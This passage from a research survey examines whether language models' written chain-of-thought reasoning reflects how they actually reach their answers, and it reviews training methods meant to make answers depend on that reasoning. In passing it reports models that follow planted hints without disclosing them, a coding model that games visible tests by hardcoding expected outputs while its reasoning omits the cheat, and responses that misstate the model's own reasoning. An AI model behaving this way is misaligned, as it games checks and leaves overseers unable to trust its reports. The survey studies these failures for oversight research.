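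Steering might have made the false claim about Messi more likely, and the model might then have derived its answer from that claim, so the invented premises don't show that the model chose its answer first and then justified it. The unsupported conclusions are better evidence that steering can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. However, Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes". They acknowledge this, and say that stopping the steering before the answer would separate the two effects.

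It is also uncertain what the direction represents. On the anachronism task, the words most closely associated with it included "impossible" for several models. The probe may therefore detect a general sense that something is wrong with the sentence, rather than a settled decision to answer "yes". An observer can infer the answer from that general sense. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* raises a similar doubt about such readings.

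All five models are small, and all the questions have two possible answers. Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Probes were considerably weaker on this model, except on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any of its answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that its answers depend more on the written reasoning, but this form of steering may not work on such a model.

### When does the answer stop changing?

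In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the first of Lanham and colleagues' tests to reasoning models, whose chains of thought are much longer. For each question, they forced the model to answer before it did any reasoning, then stopped it after every sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer again.

For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32% is an average over very different tasks:

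| Task | Answer never changed (%) | Tokens after the last change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8 | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0 | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 107 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 23.5 | 1,193 |

The 32% figure would have been much lower for the same model with more tool-selection questions and fewer maths problems. The average also leaves out brief changes. A new answer counted only if it lasted for several sentences, because forced answers often changed and then changed back. The figures for the four tasks imply that, without this rule, answers would have been counted as changing in about 37% of queries.

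The token counts seem to include only queries whose answer changed at some point, since otherwise nearly all the tokens in the tool-selection task would have come after the "last change". If so, that task's figure of 856 comes from about a dozen queries.

Datta and colleagues also measured how much accuracy Qwen3-4B lost when it had to stop reasoning early. Stopping almost immediately lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the maths problems. Stopping when a trained probe detected that the answer had settled saved around 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This works because much of the late reasoning doesn't change the answer.

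The pattern was similar on three harder benchmarks, but again with large differences. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the answer never changed in 27% of cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it never changed in 49%, although accuracy was only 5%. So an answer can be stable without being correct, because it may be a guess that the reasoning didn't change.

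Even reasoning that comes after the last change in the forced answer may have had a purpose. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers and then confirms the result by another method. A forced answer would be the same before and after the check, but if the first result had been wrong, the check might have corrected it. To find out whether the answer depended on the check, a researcher would have to change the check's result rather than cut the check off.

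The largest models in these experiments had about 30 billion parameters, and Datta and colleagues say the results might differ with larger models or longer reasoning. They also used only maths problems with single-token answers and limited the multiple-choice questions to four options. Both restrictions make it easier for an early forced answer to match the final one.

### Predictable, unused and untrue

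These results support three different claims: that somebody could have predicted the answer early, that the model didn't use the reasoning, and that the reasoning is untrue. Researchers often describe all the results as evidence of "post-hoc" reasoning.

Suppose that before a model writes any reasoning, a probe predicts it will answer that the sentence about the iPhone contains an anachronism. The model then writes that the battle took place in 1945 and that the iPhone came out in 2007, and gives the predicted answer. To test whether the model used this reasoning, a researcher could replace it with the claim that soldiers carried iPhones in 1945. If the model then answered that the sentence contains no anachronism, its answer depended on the written reasoning, even though the probe had predicted the original answer beforehand.

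Neither result shows whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The dates are correct, but a model that had learned only that "iPhone" and "bombardment" rarely occur together could write the same sentence.

Lanham and colleagues state that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled may still be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Reasoning the model did use, they add, may be unfaithful. They argue only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the answer depends on it. GPT-3.5's written steps for addition are a clearer case of unfaithful reasoning. Many of them were wrong although the answers were right, so they can't be how the model got those answers.

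The reverse case is harder to detect. Lanham and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put examples in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models gave that answer and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the examples. The models might well have used this reasoning, so that corrupting it would have changed the answer. But a test that only changes the reasoning can't reveal that it leaves out why the models favoured that answer.

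Reasoning models have the same problem. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) that added hints to benchmark questions. When the models used a hint, they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 20% of cases. This is evidence that the reasoning was incomplete, but the models may still have used it to reach their answers.

When a model writes out its thinking and then a separate response, the response can also misrepresent the thinking. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* In one example, a model wrote in its thinking that its result wasn't among the options, and that this might be due to a typo or a miscalculation. Its response then said that option A was correct "based on the provided information". Yang and colleagues report that every model they tested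 showed such mismatches, and that prompting the models to skip or shorten their thinking made the mismatches more frequent. Comparing the two texts can't show whether the thinking accurately described how the network reached its answer.

### Should the answer depend only on the reasoning?

Bao and colleagues assume that a good answer depends on the question only through the written reasoning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenged this assumption in a 2024 essay, *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, arguing that such dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful.

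An answer need not depend on the written reasoning, because a reasoner can have more than one good way to reach it. A mathematics student may recognise the answer to an exam problem immediately and then write out a derivation that she also understands and accepts. If somebody introduced an error into the derivation, she would still give the same answer. Her derivation is still honest, though it would be misleading to present it as the only reason for her answer.

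Dependence on the written reasoning isn't sufficient, because a model can use a text without using its meaning, like the predictor whose answers depended only on the length of the rationale. Rewording the reasoning is a partial check that would catch information encoded in the choice of words, but might miss information encoded in the text's length or the order of its points.

Strict dependence on the written reasoning may not be desirable. Suppose a model can immediately compute that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and somebody inserts a wrong step into its reasoning that leads to 6%. The model passes the test of dependence if it follows the wrong step and answers 6%, but fails if it ignores the mistake and answers 7.2%. Most users would prefer a model that ignores the mistake, and Cox and colleagues point out that training for helpful answers may favour such a model too.

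This is a good argument against treating a high dependence score as a goal in itself. It is a weaker defence of models that silently ignore their reasoning, because a model can recover from a mistake in a better way. The model could write that 6% must be wrong, correct the step and then answer 7.2%. Its answer would be right, and a reader could see why it differed from the earlier step. In a test that inserts a mistake and lets the model continue, the answer stays the same whether the model openly corrects the mistake or silently ignores it, so a researcher has to read the new reasoning to tell which happened.

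## Can a language model be made to answer from its written reasoning?

Some answers barely depend on the reasoning written before them, so several research groups have tried to make models rely on it. They either remove the model's other ways of reaching the answer or train the model to respond to the reasoning's content. Most of these methods make answers more sensitive to the written text, but making answers sensitive to the reasons in that text is harder.

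### Hiding the question

In the method of Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, a language model reads a question and writes a short chain of thought, limited to between 50 and 150 tokens depending on the task. The same model then has to predict the answer from this text alone, without the question. This is the strict explain-then-predict structure from *e-SNLI*, except that the model doesn't learn by imitating human explanations. It learns by reinforcement, from how well its reasoning predicts the correct answer. ("Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning.)

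For a chain of thought e and the correct answer y, the reward is

R = ln p(y | e) − ln p₀(y | e₀)

Here p is the model being trained and p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, which answers from its own reasoning e₀. If the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.8, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training also improves the model's predictions from the reasoning and penalises it for writing very differently from the original model.

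Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could still see the question when it answered. They then damaged both versions' reasoning by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how many more percentage points the version without the question lost from this damage.

| Task | Question visible | Question hidden | Extra loss from damage |
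| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and most of this loss came from MMLU. Some of the loss may be due to the training procedure. With the question hidden, a simpler variant reached 62.2% on GSM8K and another reached 62.8% on MMLU, though the version that sees the question might also improve with those variants. Viteri and colleagues also report large gains over the untrained model, such as from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K. But the untrained model is a poor baseline, because it scored 21.4% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing among four choices.

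The extra sensitivity is partly guaranteed, since a model that can't see the question has nothing to answer from without its reasoning. The addition results are more informative. Replacing 20% of the characters in the reasoning made about half of the correct answers wrong whether or not the model could see the question, because it needed its written running totals either way. So hiding the question does little to increase a model's dependence on reasoning it already needs.

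### Letting a program compute the answer

A developer can also have separate software work out the answer from what the language model writes. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the question into a program, and ordinary software, called the solver, runs the program to get the answer. In one example, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to hospital, where Dorothy's son Vincent joins them, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes, in a notation the solver can read, that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. For mathematics the model writes Python code, and for household robots it writes a goal for planning software.

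The table compares this method with an ordinary chain of thought, both using OpenAI's Codex as the language model. In the last column, Codex wrote the program but had to work out the answer itself. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Chain of thought | Program and solver | Program without solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 63.3 | 72.3 | 21.5 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 | 58.7 |
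| Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 | 39.5 |
| Robot plans | 86.4 | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 72.5 | 63.0 | – |

On GSM8K, the method's advantage comes entirely from the solver, because Codex could write good programs but was bad at computing their results. Robot plans don't need a solver as much, since each action in the plan corresponds directly to a step in the program.

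The solving step is transparent because the program contains everything that affects it. Anyone can run the program again, change a line and see whether the answer changes. The translation step is not guaranteed to be transparent, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, for example, the language model supplies both densities and the solver only compares them. If the model had first guessed "no" and then chosen a density to fit, the program would look the same.

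The programs also contain comments in plain English, which are meant to help people who can't read code. The solver doesn't run them, and they may not match the code. A reader who relies on the comments may therefore misunderstand how the solver reached the answer.

On StrategyQA, the translation into a program often failed. Among the questions that only the ordinary chain of thought got right, 29% of the errors involved the program's syntax. To fix such errors, the system in *SymbolLKG* (2026) sends the solver's error messages back to the language model, which revises the program until it runs or time is up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another remedy, in which the language model writes several translations and the system takes a majority vote on their answers. Neither remedy catches every mistake. A program that wrongly states that Vincent is Gabrielle's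 son would run without an error message, and voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar method for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition confuses faithfulness with correctness. An incorrect program still determines the answer, so it accurately shows how the solver reached it. The answer is wrong, but a reader who understands the program can find out why.

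### Training on altered rationales

Other methods leave the question visible but penalise the model for ignoring the rationale. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, FRODO, in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They had found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. FRODO uses two small language models. One learns to write reasoning and is trained to favour correct reasoning over altered or irrelevant reasoning. The other learns to answer from the question and the reasoning. A large language model writes the training examples, which include correct reasoning and "counterfactual" reasoning that leads to a different answer.

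Take the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" Correct reasoning says that Poseidon is the god of the sea and Vulcan the god of fire, so the answer is no. Altered reasoning might claim that both are gods of the sea, so the answer would be yes. For a question x with correct reasoning e and altered reasoning e′, the second model has to minimise

−ln p(no | x, e) − ln p(yes | x, e′)

The first term is the usual training objective, and the second is FRODO's counterfactual loss. FRODO can weight the terms differently, but equal weights make the effect easier to see. A model that ignores the reasoning gives "no" the same probability in both terms. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 2.41. The lowest loss such a model can get is 1.39, by giving each answer 0.5. A model that follows the reasoning and gives the matching answer 0.9 in both terms has a loss of 0.21. Because the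 question is the same in both terms, a model can get a loss below 1.39 only by using the reasoning.

FRODO adds a third term that compares the model's score for the correct answer after correct reasoning with its score after altered reasoning. It is meant to push the first score above the second by a fixed margin. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would push them the other way, but the description makes the intention clear.)

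*SCOTT* (2023) also uses a counterfactual objective. A large model writes rationales that support the correct answers, and a smaller model learns from them, with training that discourages it from ignoring them. PINTO, a 2022 system by Peifeng Wang and colleagues, trains its predictor to be less confident when the rationale is damaged, rather than to give a different answer. This seems more sensible, because a garbled rationale usually doesn't support any particular answer.

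These objectives don't seem to reduce accuracy. *SCOTT* reports accuracy comparable to that of other methods, and FRODO was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than models trained on reasoning in the standard way. FRODO also improved by 4.5% on a test of whether the model changes its answer when given counterfactual reasoning, which is a modest gain given that it was trained to do this.

Paul and colleagues also scored FRODO's rationales with a measure they call LAS. Their formula leaves out Hase and colleagues' adjustment for leakage, so a rationale can score well just by revealing the answer.

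### Changing the learning signal in reasoning models

Reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct answers, which give them no direct reason to write down what the answer was based on. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the rewards unchanged and alter how the model learns from them. The model reads the prompt, writes its reasoning and answers as usual. The changes come when the training program adjusts the network:

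| Method | Change during the adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the prompt |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the prompt, but training doesn't strengthen that link |
| CoT Gradient | Only the computation at the reasoning tokens directly changes the network |
| FACT | The program disturbs the network's internal representation of the prompt |

After training, the model can see the prompt when it answers. Unlike hiding the question, these methods therefore discourage the model from answering directly from the prompt but don't prevent it.

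In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that each came with a hint of the form "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The hint was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned the hinted number in its reasoning. All four methods made the model mention the number much more often. CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

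In another experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. With every training method, it learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs instead of repairing the code. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never contained the table. The table appeared there much more often after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but not with the gradient mask.

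The broadest test used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints. When Jia and colleagues later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. But when it followed a hint, it was much more likely to reveal it in its reasoning after CoT Gradient. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints. The two masks were impractical at this scale because the computation and memory they need grow with the square of the text's length.

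In many other recent methods, "faithful" reasoning instead means reasoning that agrees with a source. *FaithRL* (2026) reports that its training raised the share of reasoning steps supported by evidence from 51.4% to 82.5%. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes another method, also called FaithRL, for small reasoning models. It uses a separate model to check each sentence against the source, cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the sentences before it. These methods should make the claims in the reasoning more trustworthy, but a model could write only supported sentences and still take its answer directly from the question.

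Rewarding consistency between reasoning and answer has had mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often made reasoning less faithful in models that process images. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning was consistent with them helped keep the two in agreement, but training could still collapse onto shortcuts. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), casts doubt on the whole effort, citing a 2024 study in which fine-tuning, examples in the prompt and direct edits to the network's internal activity each brought only marginal improvements, which didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

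### When the answer depends on a single sentence

Suppose a chain of thought discusses four options and ends with "so the answer is B", and changing that B to C changes the model's final answer too. The answer then depends on the reasoning, but perhaps only on its last sentence. The earlier discussion may have no effect on the answer, and the model may have chosen B before writing any of it.

This case passes even a demanding definition. Jia and colleagues say that faithful reasoning e must meet three conditions, where x is the prompt and y the answer:

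H(y | e) is low, so the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.

I(x; y | e) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known.

y depends causally on e.

A chain of thought that consists only of "The answer is B" meets all three conditions. It leaves no uncertainty about the answer for the prompt to reduce, and changing the letter changes the answer. Jia and colleagues present the conditions as necessary, not sufficient, but their experiments have the same weakness. They count a hint as mentioned if the hinted number appears anywhere in the reasoning. Three quarters of the hints are correct, so a model that ignored the hint and solved the problem would often write the same number. In the code experiment, they count the reasoning as revealing the cheat if it contains the table. This would help a monitor that reads only the reasoning,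 but anyone who reads the submitted code can see the table anyway.

Markovian training, which hides the question from the predictor, also doesn't ensure that the written conclusion depends on the steps before it. One of the trained model's chains of thought adds fifteen numbers one at a time, reaches "683 + 78 = 761" and continues "The answer is 761." A predictor could copy that number and ignore the fourteen sums. The model could still see the question when it wrote that sentence, so it could have reached 761 without relying on the sums.

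In this example, the model's answer probably does depend on its written reasoning. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model can't work out the answer to a hard problem while reading the question, so it has to do the calculation in its written reasoning. This is convincing for fifteen-number sums, since the untrained model got only 1% of them right. It is much less convincing for science questions that a model can often answer immediately.

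Their results for ARC fit this worry. Cutting text from the beginning of the reasoning cost the version without the question 44 points more than the version with it, while cutting text from the end cost it only 7 points more. If the model had worked towards a conclusion, we would expect the end to matter most. One possible explanation is that it gave its answer in the opening words and then filled the remaining space. (The opening might instead have restated something essential from the question.)

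Solvers have the same loophole. A language model asked how many cars are in a car park after two join three could write a program that only prints 5. The solver would run the program faithfully, and the answer would depend on it completely. This is easier to notice in a program than in a paragraph, because a reader can see which lines the result uses. It is harder to spot a program that states a false fact and still reaches the right answer. People who checked the programs behind correct StrategyQA answers found that only 66.7% of the programs were fully correct. In one case, the system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests after stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

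One remedy is to show the predictor the reasoning without the sentence that states the answer. This would work for the four options but not for the sum, because the last calculation also contains the answer. Lanham and colleagues' test, which inserts a mistake into the reasoning, would show whether the conclusion depends on the earlier steps. If 494 is changed to 594 halfway through the sum, a model that relies on those steps should finish at 861.

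In *Towards Faithful Multi-step Reasoning through Fine-Grained Causal-aware Attribution Reasoning Distillation*, Chu, Chen and colleagues train small models on reasoning that includes citations, to make the links between steps clearer. A step that nothing later cites would be easy to spot as unused. But the models also write the citations, so these show only what the models claim to have used.

### Missing information and private meanings

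A predictor that isn't given the question needs reasoning that includes every relevant part of it. Missing details may explain part of the 13-point loss on MMLU, where the model has only 150 tokens for its reasoning and some questions and answer choices are long.

*FoCus* addresses omissions by having the model list a problem's conditions and base its reasoning on them. It reports that training on such reasoning improved average faithfulness by up to 31%, 29% and 23% for three models. These models still receive the question, but the same kind of list would also help a predictor that doesn't.

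However, a complete list of conditions is nearly a copy of the question. A predictor could solve the problem from this copy and ignore the reasoning that follows. A tight length limit makes copying harder but omissions more likely. In another experiment by Viteri and colleagues, the model had to condense 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article into 50 and then predict how the article continued. For an article on cell death, it mostly wrote a shortened copy of the opening sentences, which was useful for the task but contained no reasoning.

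The text might also carry information that a reader can't see, as when a selector encodes a label in its choice of words. Viteri and colleagues expect the penalty for unusual writing to discourage such codes. They also tested whether Llama's reasoning on GSM8K helped three other models predict the answers, and found that it helped all three more as training went on. One of them was GPT-2, which is much smaller than Llama and presumably couldn't decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that the other models followed the steps, since a sentence that announces the answer would help them just as much. They leave it to future work to test how well people understand the reasoning.

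*Making LLMs Say What They Think* addresses the gap between text and computation more directly. It uses interpretability tools to identify the strategy a network follows internally, measures how well the written reasoning agrees with that strategy, and tries to improve the agreement. This targets the accuracy of the reasoning, which none of the methods for enforcing dependence guarantees. But the approach is limited to cases where the tools can identify the strategy reliably.

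### Following a mistake

If a model must answer from its written reasoning, mistakes in that reasoning carry over to the answer. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. If the model miscopies 120 as 130, a predictor given only that reasoning will answer 117 instead of 108. If the predictor were also given the question, it might detect the error.

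FRODO's training goes further by rewarding the wrong answer whenever the reasoning supports it, even if the model could have answered correctly from the question alone.

Stronger models often resist altered reasoning. When Paul and colleagues replaced the reasoning for GSM8K problems with reasoning for altered versions of the same problems, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 56 points and GPT-4's by only 21. In a summary of the work, they explain that GPT-4 tended to judge the altered steps incorrect and write correct ones, which lowered its score for dependence on the written reasoning.

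Supporters of enforced dependence can reply that a model which follows bad reasoning will also follow good reasoning. *SCOTT* reports that improving the rationales improves its model's answers more because the model relies on them more. This matters when someone can correct the reasoning, for example by changing the miscopied 130 back to 120.

When nobody checks the reasoning, the system has to catch the mistakes itself. FRODO tries to prevent them by training its first model to write correct reasoning, but nothing stops the second model from following the errors that remain. PINTO's lower confidence could serve as a warning, but its training used damaged rationales, and a fluent rationale with one wrong number may not look damaged. A checker placed between the reasoning and the answer could compare the reasoning with the question and send it back for revision. It would find the wrong weight,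 and the predictor would still answer from the text alone. But if the checker also worked out the answer and wrote it into the revised reasoning, the prediction might no longer depend on the steps.

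## Can a model learn to reason from rationales written with the answer known?

A model that answers from its reasoning needs examples of reasoning to learn from, and whoever writes them often already knows the correct answer. The rationale therefore depends on the answer in the training data, even though the answer should depend on the rationale in the trained model. This reversal makes sense mathematically, but it can teach a model to justify answers without teaching it to reason.

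### The rationale as an unobserved variable

Most datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning. One way to learn reasoning from them is to treat the rationale as a step that nobody recorded. If r is a possible rationale, a model that explains first gives the answer y with probability

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The sum covers every rationale the model might write, each weighted by its probability. The explain-first machine in the earlier numerical example wrote r1 with probability 0.64 and r2 with probability 0.36. It answered A with probability 0.84 after r1 and 0.17 after r2, so its overall probability of answering A was 0.60.

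Suppose a dataset gives A as the correct answer. To make A more likely, training should favour the rationales that lead to it. Bayes' rule gives each rationale's share:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

For r1 this is 0.54/0.60, so knowing that the answer is A raises the probability of r1 from 0.64 to 0.90. Suppose the machine learns to write r1 with probability 0.90 when it sees only the question, and the probability of each answer after a given rationale stays the same. It will then answer A with probability of about 0.78. A second round of the same training raises the probability of r1 to about 0.98 and that of A to about 0.83.

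The target of 0.90 depends on the dataset's answer, since it would have been 0.25 if that answer had been B. But the trained model writes its rationale without seeing the dataset's answer, and its own answer still depends on that rationale.

The machine can produce rationales in these proportions without seeing the answer. In 100 attempts at the question, it will write r1 and answer A about 54 times, and write r2 and answer A about 6 times. If a developer keeps only the attempts that reached A, 90% of them contain r1. Filtering by the correct answer therefore makes the training rationales depend on that answer.

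Filtering is slow when the model rarely gets a question right, and showing the writer the answer is quicker. But a writer who has seen the answer may produce a rationale that nobody would have written from the question alone, and the formula gives such rationales almost no weight. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) avoids this problem by training a model to write rationales with probability p(r | x, y), then using them as training examples.

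### Retrying with the answer as a hint

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines filtering with hints. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, receives a few worked examples (ten for CommonsenseQA) and writes a rationale and an answer for every training question. The researchers keep the rationales that led to the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it tries again with the right answer marked. In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the word "CORRECT" follows the choice "grocery cart".

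If the second attempt reaches the right answer, the researchers add its rationale to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided. They then train the original model on the whole set and use the resulting model to start the next round. Without hints, progress stops when the model can't solve any new training questions, because the questions it fails add no rationales to the set.

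The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (word problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large, reached 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers only. The GSM8K results barely test the effect of hints, because hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA, and the run with hints lasted ten rounds longer.

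Hints sped up learning most clearly on addition. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to do well on sums of one length before it improved on the next.

The filter checks only the answer, and a random guess among five choices is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that named a property the answer must have and asserted that one choice had it, without explaining why. The worked example about grapes is not much better. Its rationale is that the answer should be where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart "makes the most sense".

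### Keeping the hard questions

The sum over rationales is the starting point for Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. They assume that the answer can be read directly off the rationale, for example from its last line. The change to the model that most increases the log-probability of the correct answer is then

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x, y) · ∇ log p(r | x)

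This means training the model on each rationale, weighted by the rationale's probability given the answer. STaR is similar, but it approximately maximises the probability of the correct answer, p(y | x), instead of its logarithm. This multiplies each question's contribution to the gradient by p(y | x). Other things being equal, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time counts nine times as much as one it gets right 10% of the time, so the model tends to learn little from hard questions.

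The TRICE method stores one rationale for each question. The first may come from a prompt that includes the answer. The model then writes new rationales from the question alone, and a new one replaces the stored one only if it leads to the right answer. A hard question can therefore keep contributing to training through its old rationale. TRICE also learns from wrong rationales by making them less likely.

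Phan and colleagues tested these methods on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. They used Google's PaLM 2, leaving the network unchanged and training only a set of numbers placed before the prompt. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Human rationales | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
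| Several attempts per question, filtered | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Plain filtering did best on GSM8K, so a model that can already solve some of the problems may not need to see the answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, STaR did worse than training on answers alone. Phan and colleagues think the model may have memorised a few rationales, since most of these tasks had only 150 training examples.

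They also tried training a separate model to write rationales after being shown the correct answer. In one run, it wrote almost the same reasoning as the ordinary model, then gave the correct answer whether or not it followed from that reasoning. Its word probabilities differed from the ordinary model's by about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) before the final answer and 42.5 nats from there on. A model trained on such text would learn to give answers that don't depend on the reasoning before them, which is the opposite of what the training is for.

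Researchers still compare new methods with STaR. *EpiCaR* (2026) says that STaR often makes a model's calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. One possible reason is that the training set contains only rationales that ended in the right answer, so the model gets no practice at expressing doubt.

### Explanations by people who had seen the label

The crowdworkers who wrote the explanations in *e-SNLI* also had the label in view. The label even came before part of the input, because the workers who created SNLI, as Kumar and Talukdar recount, received a premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label. The explain-first model that Camburu and colleagues trained on *e-SNLI* therefore learned to imitate explanations that people wrote after seeing the label. Liang and colleagues trained their models in both orders on explanations written the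 same way.

This isn't necessarily a fault, because the formula also calls for rationales that depend on the correct answer. It matters, though, whether a person could have reached the explanation without knowing the label, as they could have with the crowdworker's explanation of the swing pair. But an explanation like "The premise doesn't tell us whether the hypothesis is true" only restates the label, so it doesn't help a model decide which label is right.

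Explanations written after the label is known also leave out the alternatives. Someone without the label might first assume the woman is the child's mother, then realise that nothing in the premise supports this. The crowdworkers didn't need to consider and reject the wrong labels, so a model that imitates them gets little training in revising its first answer.

### Students that never need to write a rationale

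Developers often train a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher and the much smaller T5-Base as the student. The student learns two separate tasks: producing the label when the input contains one marker, and producing PaLM's rationale when it contains another. After training, it can produce the label without the rationale.

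They compared this with training on labels only and with training the student to write the rationale followed by the label in a single text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ANLI is a harder collection of sentence pairs than SNLI, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
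| Rationale, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

A student that learned to predict labels and write rationales as separate tasks needed only an eighth of the e-SNLI training examples to beat a student trained on the full dataset with labels alone. PaLM wrote the rationales without seeing the datasets' labels, so some rationales presumably argued for a different answer from the label the student learned. Hsieh and colleagues still found that the rationales helped.

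In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained student models on the same rationales and changed only the rationale's position relative to the answer. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given the correct label and wrote a rationale for it. The students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, answered three sets of multiple-choice questions, including QuaRel, a set about simple physical comparisons. In a separate test, the words of each training rationale were shuffled. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three students.

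| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

Every student did better on every task when the rationale came after the label, although one of the nine differences was only about half a point. A student that writes the label first can't use the rationale to choose it, so the rationales must have helped by changing the network during training. Once trained, the student could stop writing after the label without losing any accuracy.

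The students needed little of the argument in a rationale to benefit from it. One rationale was that bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds and so could probably throw a baseball faster. Shuffling the words in such rationales made little difference when the rationale came after the label. Keeping only the 15 words or word pieces that a gradient-based method rated most important worked about as well as keeping the full rationale. But 15 words merely similar in meaning to the answer gave almost no benefit, so the useful words were those that connected the question to the answer.

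Accuracy collapsed when shuffled rationales came before the label, but this is weaker evidence that students use coherent reasoning when they write it first than it may seem. QuaRel questions have two choices, so guessing would give about 50%, but the average was 32.9%. Many responses probably contained no usable answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues blanked out much of the rationale, the students often filled their responses with blanks until they reached the length limit.

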